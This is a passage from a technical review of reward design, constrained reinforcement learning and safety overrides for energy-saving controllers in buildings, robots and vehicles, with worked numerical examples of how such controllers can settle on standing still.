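The indoor temperature people find comfortable varies with the season. One standard model in the review puts the neutral indoor temperature at 0.31 times the average outdoor temperature plus 17.8 °C. That gives 20.9 °C when the outdoor average is 10 °C and 27.1 °C when it is 30 °C. According to this model, a penalty for deviating from a fixed 24 °C would make the controller use energy in summer to remove warmth that people do not mind.

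In *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling*, Yu, Schreck and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for simulated buildings in five cities, weighting energy at 0.1 and comfort at 0.9. They rescored these controllers at other weights and compared them with the climate model's default settings. In London and New York, the defaults scored better once the energy weight passed about 0.5. In Beijing, Hong Kong and Singapore, the learned controllers outscored the defaults up to a higher energy weight.

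The default for Singapore set the cooling threshold at 380 kelvin (107 °C), so the air conditioning never ran. At energy weights above Singapore's crossing point, a building with no cooling therefore outscored one with learned cooling. Yu and colleagues did not retrain the controllers at these higher weights, and retrained controllers might have outscored the default beyond that point.

A trained policy can transfer between climates more easily than these crossing points suggest. The controller trained in Beijing, which has cold winters and hot summers, beat the default in all the other cities. The one trained in Singapore's steady heat did not transfer as well. But a policy that transfers still keeps the exchange rate it was trained with, even if that rate doesn't suit the new building.

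### Weights that adjust themselves

Walking robots present the same tuning problem, often with many more terms. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, replaced fixed weights with a rule called ROGER that recalculates them during training. The designer chooses a threshold τ for each penalty in physical units, such as a body tilt of 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. The program estimates each penalty R, with a margin for random exploration, and calculates

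Δ = the smaller of 1 and Σ(Rᵢ/τᵢ)²

The task reward gets a weight of 1 − Δ. The penalties share the remaining Δ in proportion to their squared ratios (Rᵢ/τᵢ)². If sideways tilt is the only penalty, the task reward has 99 percent of the weight at a tilt of 0.02 radians, 75 percent at 0.1 and 19 percent at 0.18. At 0.2 its weight is zero, and the robot earns reward only by straightening up.

In simulation, a 60-kilogram four-legged robot trained with ROGER reached 0.6 metres per second and exceeded a tilt threshold once in 50,000 time steps. A carefully tuned fixed penalty also kept the robot level, and it exceeded the threshold three times in 25,000 steps, but it reached only about 0.3 metres per second. The paper reports a 50 percent improvement in speed, although these rounded speeds differ by a factor of two. With no penalty, the robot was about as fast as with ROGER but tilted by more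 than 30 degrees.

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong then trained the real robot from scratch. It completed five trials of about an hour each without falling, stayed within the tilt limits and reached 0.3 metres per second. A wheeled frame with slack ropes was there to catch it if it fell.

ROGER assumes that the best behaviour incurs almost no penalty. That is reasonable for tilt, since a robot can walk fast and stay level, but every useful movement takes some energy. The team tested ROGER on a simulated one-legged hopper with a penalty on motor torque. The hopper used 57 percent less torque than under the standard reward and travelled 20 percent further, although the method no longer ruled out falls. A threshold below what movement requires would be riskier. As the robot began to move, the task weight would drop to zero, leaving only the penalty, which the robot could minimise by standing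 still. Designers using ROGER choose thresholds instead of weights, and although thresholds are easier to judge, they can still be wrong.

### Guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged

Some added terms are meant only to speed up learning. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell identified a form of guidance, potential-based shaping, that cannot change which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′

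F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode these terms cancel in pairs. What remains is −Φ at the starting state, provided the potential is zero once the episode has ended. Every policy that starts from the same state receives the same total, so their ranking stays the same.

In the invented highway example from the first section, driving 1,000 metres scored −80 on fuel alone, while standing still scored −15. Adding a point for every ten metres raised the score for driving to 20. If the points instead come from an undiscounted potential equal to the distance travelled divided by ten, the car earns the same points as it drives but loses all 100 at the last step. The total for driving returns to −80, so standing still scores higher again.

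Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is optimal, so it can make that policy easier to find but cannot remove a degenerate optimum. A comfort penalty has to change the ranking of policies, so its weight has to be right, whereas the weight on a potential affects only how fast the controller learns.

Hints cause trouble when designers add them without the guarantee. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on learned driving and judged that at least 13 used hints, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane. They examined eight of these in detail, and none separated the hints from the true objective or discussed a guarantee. One reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

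Knox and colleagues do not object to penalties on real outcomes. With correct weights, giving up some fuel economy to avoid a collision raises the total value of a trip. A reward term that only hints at good behaviour has no value of its own, so a strong learner can increase it while making the outcomes that matter worse.

The distinction can be hard to apply. In *Eco-driving for Electric Connected Vehicles at Signalized Intersections*, Jiang, Zhang and Li (2022) used the reward to restrict frequent lane changes and sudden changes of acceleration, because an energy-saving car can disrupt the drivers around it, which they call "selfish" driving. Disruption is a real problem, but lane changes are only a proxy for it, since some disturb nobody. The team therefore also simulated the effect on surrounding traffic, and reported energy savings without interrupting human drivers.

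### Penalising side effects without listing them

All these penalties require the designer to know what the reward left out. Two other methods penalise the controller for any unnecessary change to its surroundings. Both compare what happened with a *baseline*, usually what would have happened if the controller had done nothing.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many situations an action has put out of reach:

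d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

The sum runs over all |S| possible states s. R(b; s) measures how easily the controller could reach s from the baseline state b, and R(c; s) measures how easily it could reach s from the current state c. In the simplest version, where each state is either reachable or not, an action that makes 10 of 100 states unreachable has a penalty of 0.1. The program multiplies d by a weight and subtracts the result from the task reward.

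Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*, asks how an action changes the controller's ability to pursue other goals:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Each Qᵢ is the best return the controller could still earn under an alternative reward i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The total reward is R − λ × penalty/scale, where the scale is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). The alternative rewards need not resemble what the designers want. In one test, five randomly generated ones were enough to prevent the side effect.

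The choice of baseline can create new faults. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty also counts changes the controller did not cause, which gives it a reason to prevent them. In a simulated restaurant, the controller took a dish off a conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it. If the baseline is a world in which the controller never acted, the controller may undo its own work. In another test, it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to break. Both teams therefore favour a *stepwise* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment.

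With the stepwise baseline, doing nothing never incurs a penalty. When Turner and colleagues raised λ, the maximum penalty, above 1, their simulated agent stopped going to its goal. Reaching the goal ended the episode and left the agent unable to pursue any other reward, so it incurred the full penalty and earned 1 − λ. That was 0.33 at λ = 0.67 but would be −0.2 at λ = 1.2, while staying away scores zero. In an energy-saving machine, such a penalty would add to the existing incentive to rest.

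"Doing nothing" is also hard to define for a machine in motion. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the controller takes no action. If side effects are measured against that crash, almost any damage looks harmless. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but note that such a default is difficult to define for every task.

Neither measure fits the failures of energy-saving controllers well. A car that has stopped on a highway can start again, and a hot office can cool down, so a penalty on irreversible changes would be close to zero in both cases. The lost time and the uncomfortable afternoon are permanent, but the penalty includes them only if the state description does.

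Both teams tested their methods in gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves from square to square, rather than on physical machines or in simulators of them. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact calculation is impractical for anything more complex because it compares every pair of states. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses the choice of λ by adjusting it during operation to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It also replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scores.

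### Safety penalties that make a machine stop

A penalty for falling or crashing can produce the same standstill as a penalty for energy. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 90-centimetre humanoid robot in simulation to follow speed commands over stepping stones and narrow beams. Policies trained from scratch tended to halt in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. The robot never crossed when trained with only the ordinary reward for matching the commanded speed.

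The published reward weights may explain this. A robot that stands upright and faces the right way can earn up to 3.1 points per step, and matching the commanded speed adds at most 2. If a fall forfeits all later reward, a halted robot gets nothing for speed, and the other penalties are negligible, then halting scores better than moving whenever the chance of falling exceeds 1 − 3.1/5.1, or 39 percent. A robot early in training probably falls more often than that on stepping stones.

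Chen and colleagues added a bonus of 1.5 points whenever the robot's forward speed was between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. On the same assumptions, the bonus raises the acceptable risk of falling to 53 percent. The wide band also lets the robot slow down to place its feet and still collect the bonus. The finished policy crossed such terrain on the real robot. A reward for reaching a target is the more common remedy, but this robot could not track its position.

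The same problem arises in learned driving. Knox and colleagues discuss the objection that a realistic collision penalty would teach an unskilled car not to move at all. They reply that designers can start with a competent policy, or start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The final reward still reflects the risk people would accept.

### Comparing a crash, a parked car and a safe trip

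Designers can detect some of these faults before training. Knox and colleagues propose calculating the total reward for three imagined trips. In one, the car drives well but crashes halfway, in another it stays parked, and in the third it arrives safely. Under any sensible reward, the crash should score lowest and the safe trip highest.

The following example uses an invented ten-kilometre trip, with one point per kilometre of progress:

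| Fuel cost per km | Crash penalty | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Safe trip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | Crashing beats parking |
| 0.4 | 50 | −47 | 0 | 6 | Correct order |
| 1.2 | 50 | −51 | 0 | −2 | Parking beats arriving |

The last row is the degenerate optimum of an energy objective, and it takes three sums to find.

Knox and colleagues could apply the test to nine published driving rewards. Seven scored the crash above the parked car. For the other two they asked a harder question, which is how often a car could crash before parking became the better choice. If p is the share of trips that end safely, the two options are equal when

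G(parked) = p × G(safe trip) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a trip. In the middle row of the table, p is 47/53, or 89 percent. That is about one collision every 83 kilometres, so a reward that puts the trips in the correct order can still tolerate appalling driving. None of the nine published rewards demanded safer driving than a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The strictest would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they do.

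For the invented reward to require a million kilometres per collision, the crash penalty would have to be about 600,000 points, while a safe trip earns 6. With a penalty that large, a car that is still learning would score best by staying parked, so it matters which policy training starts from and that the penalty is raised gradually.

The test covers only the trips that someone thinks to write down. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error, much as the Interstate 24 team did when it added its gap penalties. Weights chosen this way may suit only the algorithm and training time used to choose them. The comparison can also be used after training. If an odd trip scores higher than the same trip with only the fault removed, the reward probably contains a loophole.

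## Constraints the learner may not trade away

Designers often cannot say what weight a penalty should have, but they usually know how hot a room may get or how many watts a battery can supply. A constraint lets them state that limit directly. The standard framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which keeps the reward separate from one or more costs. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the general form. With a single cost it is

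maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J_r(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_c(π) is its expected cost, and d is the limit on that cost. The cost might be the energy used in an episode or the degree-hours of discomfort. A policy is *feasible* if it meets every such limit, and the learner seeks the feasible policy with the highest expected return.

### How the multiplier changes during training

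Most learning algorithms maximise a single number, so designers combine the reward and the limit using a multiplier λ:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Suppose training searches for the policy with the highest L, while λ takes whatever value makes L lowest. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and L falls without bound as λ grows. If a policy stays within the limit, the lowest possible L is its ordinary return, at λ = 0. Every feasible policy therefore has a higher L than every infeasible one, and the policy with the highest L solves the constrained problem.

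In practice the program adjusts the policy and the multiplier in turn. Wang, Tao and Liu (2026), in *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, did this for simulated underwater vehicles with a limit on average thruster power. One training cycle has four steps:

1. Run the current policy in many simulated vehicles and record the reward and the power.
2. Estimate how much each action improved the reward and how much it raised the power.
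3. Change the network to favour actions with a high reward advantage minus λ times the power disadvantage.
4. Update the multiplier: λ ← λ + η × (average power − d), where η is a step size, and keep λ within fixed bounds.

The invented figures below show the last step with a limit of 1 kilowatt and η = 1.

| Round | λ during the round | Average power | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.80 kW | 0.80 |
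| 2 | 0.80 | 1.50 kW | 1.30 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 1.10 kW | 1.40 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 0.90 kW | 1.30 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 0.95 kW | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 1.00 kW | 1.25 |

While the vehicle exceeds its limit, the multiplier λ rises every round, which increases the penalty on each watt. Once the vehicle is below its limit, λ falls and the task reward regains influence. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their training runs, where λ rose, then fell and settled.

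Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that using a fixed penalty is the same as updating the penalty weight λ with a step size of zero. The designer of a fixed penalty chooses λ and finds out after training how much power the controller uses, whereas a constraint lets the designer choose the power limit and leaves training to find λ. In both cases the learner trades reward against power use at the current value of λ, so even a constrained learner can exceed its limit during training. The constraint also doesn't enforce the limit after training, whereas a rule applied outside the learner can.

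Wang and colleagues tested three vehicles on four tasks each. The constrained controllers used the least power in all 12 combinations, between 14 and 65 percent less than controllers with no energy objective. A fixed energy reward did much worse, and in six combinations it used more power than having no energy objective. But that reward measured the size of the thruster commands, while the constraint measured electrical power, so some of the constraint's advantage may come from measuring the right quantity. Wang and colleagues also do not report the limits in watts, so readers cannot tell how accurately the method hits a target.

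Ramirez and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, though on a classification task rather than a physical machine. They required the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70 percent, and tried the same 20 numbers first as penalty weights and then as step sizes for the multiplier. None of the weights brought the average within a percentage point of the target, but 15 of the step sizes did. A finer search might have found a suitable weight, but testing each one takes a full training run.

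### When no single weight gives the right policy

In the office example from the previous section, no comfort weight made partial cooling to 30 °C the single best choice. Partial cooling causes 20 degree-hours of discomfort, so a designer can specify it directly by minimising energy use with discomfort capped at 20 degree-hours.

The plain multiplier method may still not settle there. Below a multiplier of 0.5, switching the cooling off scores best, so the room exceeds the limit and the multiplier rises. Above 0.5, full cooling scores best, so the room stays below the limit and the multiplier falls. The controller then alternates between the two. It meets the limit on average, but whenever training stops, the saved policy is either no cooling or full cooling.

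*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem with a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. No fixed weighting of the rewards makes the robot learn this, and ordinary multiplier training is not guaranteed to converge to a suitable policy either. The paper's solution is to give the policy the multiplier as an input and keep updating the multiplier during operation, so that the robot keeps switching between regions and spends the required time in each. The paper proves that this meets the requirements in the long run, provided some policy can meet them with some margin.

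Damping is the simpler remedy. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) treats the multiplier update as a controller that responds only to accumulated error and therefore overshoots. Adding terms for the current error and its rate of change reduces the swings. Ramirez and colleagues used a version of this method on a small mathematical problem that no fixed weight can solve, and it found the correct answer at every limit they tested.

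### Which formulation excludes standing still

A designer can write an energy-saving task as a constrained problem either by minimising energy subject to a minimum level of service or by maximising service subject to an energy limit. The table illustrates the difference with the three gaits that Fu and colleagues trained for a four-legged robot. It treats these gaits and standing still as the only options, and counts mechanical power, which is zero at a standstill.

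| Behaviour | Speed | Power | Least power, at least 0.9 m/s | Most speed, at most 50 W | Most speed, at most 10 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0 m/s | 0 W | Infeasible | Feasible | **Best** |
| Walk | 0.353 m/s | 10.8 W | Infeasible | Feasible | Infeasible |
| Trot | 0.970 m/s | 40.0 W | **Best** | **Best** | Infeasible |
| Bounce | 1.439 m/s | 130.5 W | Feasible | Infeasible | Infeasible |

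Only the minimum-service constraint rules out standing still. An energy limit always permits it here, and the learner chooses to move only because the other gaits earn more reward. If the limit drops below the energy needed for the slowest gait, the learner stands still.

If the 10-watt limit applies to average power, the robot can also meet it by walking about 92 percent of the time and resting otherwise. *Opportunistic Learning for Markov Decision Systems with Application to Smart Robots* (2024) simulates a robot that can ration its power in this way. Moving uses one unit of power, or two when the robot carries an object, and staying put uses none. With an average limit of 0.9, the robot kept working and used 0.886.

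A real robot also needs power to stand. If the limit is lower than that, the robot cannot stay upright, and the multiplier keeps growing until energy outweighs the task completely and the robot probably ends up lying on the floor. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means the limit cannot be met, so designers should plot it during training.

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, tested a minimum-service constraint on a simulated Minitaur, another four-legged robot. They minimised motor power subject to a minimum forward speed. For comparison, they trained controllers with fixed energy penalties and a speed reward that stopped increasing at the target. With a target of 0.5 metres per second, the averages were:

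| Training method | Speed | Power cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight 0.003 | 0 m/s | 61 W |
| Fixed weight 0.001 | 0.63 m/s | 251 W |
| Fixed weight 0.0003 | 0.63 m/s | 333 W |
| Fixed weight 0.0001 | 0.76 m/s | 808 W |
| Minimum-speed constraint | 0.55 m/s | 143 W |

The power term includes an added penalty when a leg hits the body. With the largest fixed weight on this term, the robot stood still at all five target speeds, from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second. The robot trained with a speed constraint exceeded each target by no more than 0.05 metres per second. It did not always use the least power. At the lowest target, it used 127 watts, while a robot trained with a fixed weight of 0.001 used 104 watts but fell slightly short of the required speed.

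### A humanoid with an energy limit

*ECO* uses the other formulation on hardware. A team at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence trained a controller for BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 centimetres tall, to follow speed commands within an energy limit, measured by the mechanical power of the leg motors. A second constraint, on symmetry, required that mirroring the robot's observations left to right also mirror the network's actions, with an average squared error of at most 0.05.

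To choose the energy limit, the team started from an ordinary learned controller that used about 100 joules in a 24-second episode at 0.1 metres per second. They tried limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules and looked for the lowest at which the robot still learned, within 1,500 training rounds, to stay upright for most of the episode. They chose 60 joules, or 2.5 watts. In a finer search, 50 joules also worked. They set limits of 70 joules for 0.15 metres per second and 80 joules for 0.2 metres per second. The method still needs a search, but the limit is in units that an engineer can interpret.

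The printed formula does not quite match these limits. It discounts energy by a factor of 0.90 at each control step, with 100 steps per second, so it cannot produce a 24-second total. The published curves use the undiscounted total, which settles at 60 joules.

Rewards for lifting the feet and stepping on schedule help explain why BRUCE kept walking under the energy limit. The reward for matching forward speed gave little incentive to walk slowly, since at a command of 0.1 metres per second a motionless robot would still earn 90 percent of it. A designer who copied the energy limit but left out the foot-lifting and stepping rewards could end up with a robot that stands still.

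The team compared four ways of enforcing the same two limits in simulation, with ten random starting points each:

| Method | How it enforces a limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a multiplier | Met the energy limit; stable and fast |
| P3O | Fixed-weight penalty on violations | Met both limits, but more slowly |
| IPO | Penalty that rises steeply near the limit | Broke the energy limit at a weight of 1; shorter episodes at 10 |
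| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting a violated cost | Met the limits, but training was unstable |

PPO-Lagrangian was chosen, and it reached about 60 joules with multiplier step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. The comparison was not exhaustive, since P3O was run with only one penalty weight and IPO with two. Standard proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was also tested with nine energy-penalty weights. Low weights saved little energy, and high ones made the robot fall.

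Adding limits on self-collision, foot speed at contact and foot clearance to the energy limit made the results worse. Episodes became much shorter, and no method met the self-collision limit. With the energy limit alone, however, the robot walked unnaturally.

On the real robot, the team reports about 6 times less energy than model predictive control, which repeatedly plans the next movements using a model of the robot, and 2.3 times less than standard PPO. Those ratios come from a graph of cumulative energy in single runs. The averages over ten runs of ten seconds give slightly smaller ones:

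| | Model predictive control | PPO with energy penalty | ECO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware: speed | 0.124 m/s | 0.126 m/s | 0.122 m/s |
| Hardware: motor power | 9.12 W | 3.91 W | 1.75 W |
| Simulation, 0.1 m/s command | 9.27 W | 3.15 W | 2.37 W |
| Simulation, 0.2 m/s command | 10.86 W | 5.18 W | 3.51 W |

By these averages, model predictive control used 5.2 times as much power as ECO on hardware, and PPO used 2.2 times as much. In the Gazebo simulator, the ratios were 3.1 to 3.9 for model predictive control and 1.3 to 1.5 for PPO. The paper does not explain why ECO's advantage was larger on the real robot.

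The hardware speeds match closely because the team selected runs with similar speeds, which is reasonable for comparing power, but those runs may not be typical. The PPO controller already had an energy penalty, so the ratio of 2.2 compares a constraint with a penalty. Its size depends on how well the team tuned that penalty, and the paper does not report which of the nine weights the team used on the robot. All the figures cover only motor power, not the electronics or the heat produced by holding a joint still. ECO walked with straighter knees and lower knee torque, so its heat losses probably fell too.

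### An acceptable average with a terrible worst day

The constraint J_c(π) ≤ d limits an average, and a few disastrous episodes can hide among many good ones. Suppose two cooling controllers must average no more than 5 degree-hours of discomfort per afternoon:

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten afternoons | 4 degree-hours on each | 0 on nine, 40 on one |
| Average | 4 | 4 |
| Afternoons above 10 degree-hours | None | 10% |
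| Average of the worst tenth | 4 | 40 |

Both meet the limit, though B leaves the office without effective cooling one afternoon in ten. *Saute RL* (2022) reports similar behaviour in a simulated car that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Under an ordinary multiplier method, the average safety cost during training was 16.65, but it was 51 or more in one episode in ten and at least 64 in one in a hundred.

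A *chance constraint* limits how often a bad outcome may occur, for example by allowing more than 10 degree-hours on at most 5 percent of afternoons. Controller B fails this test. A controller that overheats the office one afternoon in twenty would pass, however hot the office gets, because the constraint limits only how often violations occur, not how large they are.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) also measures the size of violations. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as the expected cost in the worst share α of cases. The last row of the table gives CVaR with α at 10 percent, and a limit of 10 degree-hours would rule out B. That limit would also rule out the once-in-twenty controller if its bad afternoons reach 40 degree-hours each, because its worst tenth would then average 20.

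*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) updates the multiplier using CVaR, the average cost of the worst cases. Because CVaR is never lower than the overall average, the multiplier rises faster after a violation and falls more slowly afterwards. In the *Saute RL* experiment, a CVaR limit reduced the average cost from 16.65 to 1.02. At least nine in ten episodes had no cost, but one in a hundred still had a cost of 39 or more. *Saute RL*'s own method, which tracks the remaining safety allowance and includes it in the policy's input, reduced the 99th-percentile cost to zero with nearly the same task reward as the ordinary multiplier method.

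Rare events are hard to estimate. The worst 1 percent of 100 episodes is a single episode, so one lucky or unlucky run would shift the multiplier. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, report that CVaR estimates become unstable when the permitted rate of violations is very low. They instead limit the probability of a violation, using an estimate that stays stable at such low rates, and derive a bound on how far the policy can exceed the limit during training.

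Some requirements should allow no violations. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, consider an average limit suitable for resources such as battery charge but not for collisions, where they require zero probability of a violation. For an energy-saving robot, this suggests an average limit on energy and a much stricter one on falls. Meeting a strict limit in training is evidence only about the situations that training covered. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) therefore combines a CVaR limit with a separate check of the finished policy. Its cost signal also starts when the robot comes within a danger distance, which warns the learner before a collision.

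### Policies that settle on the limit

If better service always takes more energy, a controller that minimises energy will provide the least service allowed. Bohez and colleagues required a simulated humanoid to earn an average walking reward of at least 0.9 out of 1. It averaged 0.903 in the second half of each episode, while a controller trained for reward alone earned 0.984. The highway cars likewise kept the largest gap allowed. The minimum should therefore be a level of service that users would accept all the time.

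A policy that operates right at the limit of a constraint has no room for error. The humanoid's average over the whole episode, including the start, was only 0.869. At 0.2 metres per second, ECO stayed within its 3.3-watt limit in the simulator where it was trained, but used 3.51 watts in Gazebo, 6 percent over the limit. Bohez and colleagues trained one Minitaur controller for all speeds up to 0.5 metres per second. When they asked it for 0.6, it fell short by 0.04 metres per second and its power use more than doubled.

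Training can become unstable near a limit. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) add an incentive to stay inside the limit and a penalty that increases gradually as the policy approaches it. A simpler option is to train with a stricter limit than the machine needs. The controller then uses some extra energy, and tests outside the training simulator can show how large the margin should be.

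A minimum average speed has another weakness, because a robot could meet it by alternately sprinting and standing still. Bohez and colleagues addressed this by learning a separate multiplier for each situation, so that the minimum applied throughout the run. The Minitaur then tracked its target speed more closely. With a single multiplier, training swung between policies that were too slow and too fast.

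### When the limit measures the wrong thing

A constraint is also a proxy, and a learner can exploit it like any other. In the earlier example, a car raised the mean speed by parking on a highway ramp, so it would satisfy a constraint on minimum mean speed. It would also satisfy a chance constraint or a CVaR limit on the same quantity, because a stricter statistic cannot add information missing from the measurement. The parked car would violate a rule that every car must finish its trip within five minutes.

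Energy limits can be gamed in the same way as energy penalties. A limit on mechanical joint power, for example, would let a robot crouch motionless while its motors use energy to hold the pose. This error may be harder to notice than a poor penalty, because the controller stays within the stated limit.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty can be the better choice for a proxy with no clear threshold. A limit of 20 degree-hours makes sense if a contract or safety rule sets it. If the number is a guess, the constraint still treats 19.9 as fully acceptable and 20.1 as unacceptable, and the designer might learn more by comparing several policies across the range.

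### When doing nothing satisfies every limit

A controller can easily meet collision and fall limits by not moving. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) used CPO, an established method for constrained reinforcement learning, to train a simulated robot hand to turn a pen without dropping it. As they lowered the permitted rate of drops, the hand dropped the pen less often but also did less with it, and at a limit of 0.01 it did not move at all.

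Mani and colleagues attribute this to heavy penalties for failures early in training, which made the learner stop exploring before it had found a safe way to turn the pen. They trained a second network to estimate how many steps the machine is from a failure, and gave that estimate to the policy so it could distinguish risky situations from safe ones. Across several simulated tasks, this improved performance and reduced violations during training. They still had to use a limit of 0.1 for the hand, because the policy learned nothing with a limit of zero.

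Wagner and colleagues trace part of the problem to CPO itself. When a policy breaks the limit, CPO ignores the reward and reduces the cost as fast as it can. This often means avoiding any place where something could go wrong, even if the machine could learn to act safely there. Their method requires only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction at each update, which leaves room to improve at the task. They report high safety and strong task performance on simulated navigation and locomotion benchmarks.

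If standing still is the best feasible policy, better training cannot help, and the designer has to add a minimum-service constraint to the safety or energy limit. One of Wang and colleagues' vehicles, told to hover at a set point, used 61 percent less power under its limit, but its success rate fell from 71 to 56 percent. The limit allowed that drop, but a required success rate of 70 percent would have made the policy infeasible. The recent experiments mostly limit energy or danger, and the clearest test of a minimum-service constraint against standing still is still the 2019 experiment with a simulated Minitaur.

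It may be impossible to meet both limits at once. None of the gaits in the earlier table reaches 0.9 metres per second on 30 watts. In training, at least one multiplier would keep growing, and the designer could tell from this that the robot needs a better gait, a bigger battery or a slower schedule. With only the 30-watt limit, the robot would walk at 0.353 metres per second and training would appear to have succeeded.

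## Overrides and fallback controllers

An override can enforce a limit while the machine is running. It sits between the policy and the machine, lets acceptable actions through and replaces the others. Overrides differ in how far ahead they calculate and in how much they change the policy's action.

### A rule that acts at a threshold

The simplest override compares one measurement with a limit, as the gap rules on the Interstate 24 cars did. In an office, such a rule could work as follows:

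1. The policy chooses how hard to run the cooling.
2. While the thermostat reads 28 °C or less, the rule passes that choice on.
3. Above 28 °C, the rule runs the cooling at full power until the room is down to 26 °C.
4. The policy then regains control.

The two temperatures differ so that the equipment does not switch on and off every few minutes. If the policy has learned to save energy by keeping the cooling off, the room will drift between 26 and 28 °C all afternoon. The occupants avoid the worst of the heat, but the learned controller contributes nothing, and the office is in effect cooled by an ordinary thermostat.

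A threshold also has to leave enough time to act. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 150 metres to stop if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared. If the rule starts braking 50 metres from a stationary lorry, the car will hit it at about 24 metres per second. A fixed threshold of 150 metres would prevent this crash but make slow cars brake far too early.

### A shield that blocks actions leading to forbidden states

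A shield is a program that blocks any action that could lead to a forbidden state, such as a collision, or to a state from which a forbidden one is unavoidable. Before the machine runs, the designer lists the forbidden states. The program then adds every state from which all available actions lead to a listed state, and repeats this until the list stops growing.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary lorry on a road divided into blocks. It is travelling at three blocks per step with six free blocks ahead. At each step, the car can speed up or slow down by at most one block per step, and then it moves at the new speed.

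| Next speed | Free blocks left after the move | Blocks then needed to stop | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | Blocks it |
| 3 | 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Allows it |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | Allows it |

Speeding up would not cause a collision on this step, so a rule that checked only the next position would allow it. The car would collide one step later, because it could slow only to three blocks per step and would have only two free blocks ahead.

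*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced a way to build shields automatically. The designer writes the requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for what must always, never or eventually happen, and supplies a simplified model of the environment. The shield does not depend on how the learning algorithm works. For an energy-saving car, the designer could forbid standing still for more than five steps while the road ahead is free, which would rule out the degenerate optimum of never moving.

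The method needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of variables. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit for a related exact method at about six continuous variables. The paper's simulated car had more than 40, so the researchers trained a neural network to approximate the safe region.

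### The smallest correction that keeps a car safe

A shield either allows or blocks an action. A control barrier function can instead change the action just enough to keep the system safe. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrated the approach on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

The designer chooses a function B of the state that is zero or positive when the system is safe and negative when it is not. The barrier condition is

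dB/dt ≥ −αB

where α is a positive constant. If α is 0.5 per second, B may fall at a rate of no more than half its current value per second. The permitted rate shrinks as B approaches zero, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there. At each moment, the program looks for the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies the condition.

*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) applies this to one car following another. The following car must keep a time gap of at least 1.8 seconds, so with a gap of D metres and a speed of v metres per second,

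B = D − 1.8v

The gap changes at a rate equal to the leader's speed minus the follower's, and the speed changes at the rate of the acceleration a. Therefore

dB/dt = v_lead − v − 1.8a

Putting this into the barrier condition and solving for a gives the largest acceleration allowed:

a ≤ (v_lead − v + α(D − 1.8v)) / 1.8

The table uses invented situations in which the car travels at 30 metres per second, α is 0.5 and the policy's proposed acceleration is 1 metre per second squared.

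| Gap | Leader's speed | B | Largest acceleration allowed | Action carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
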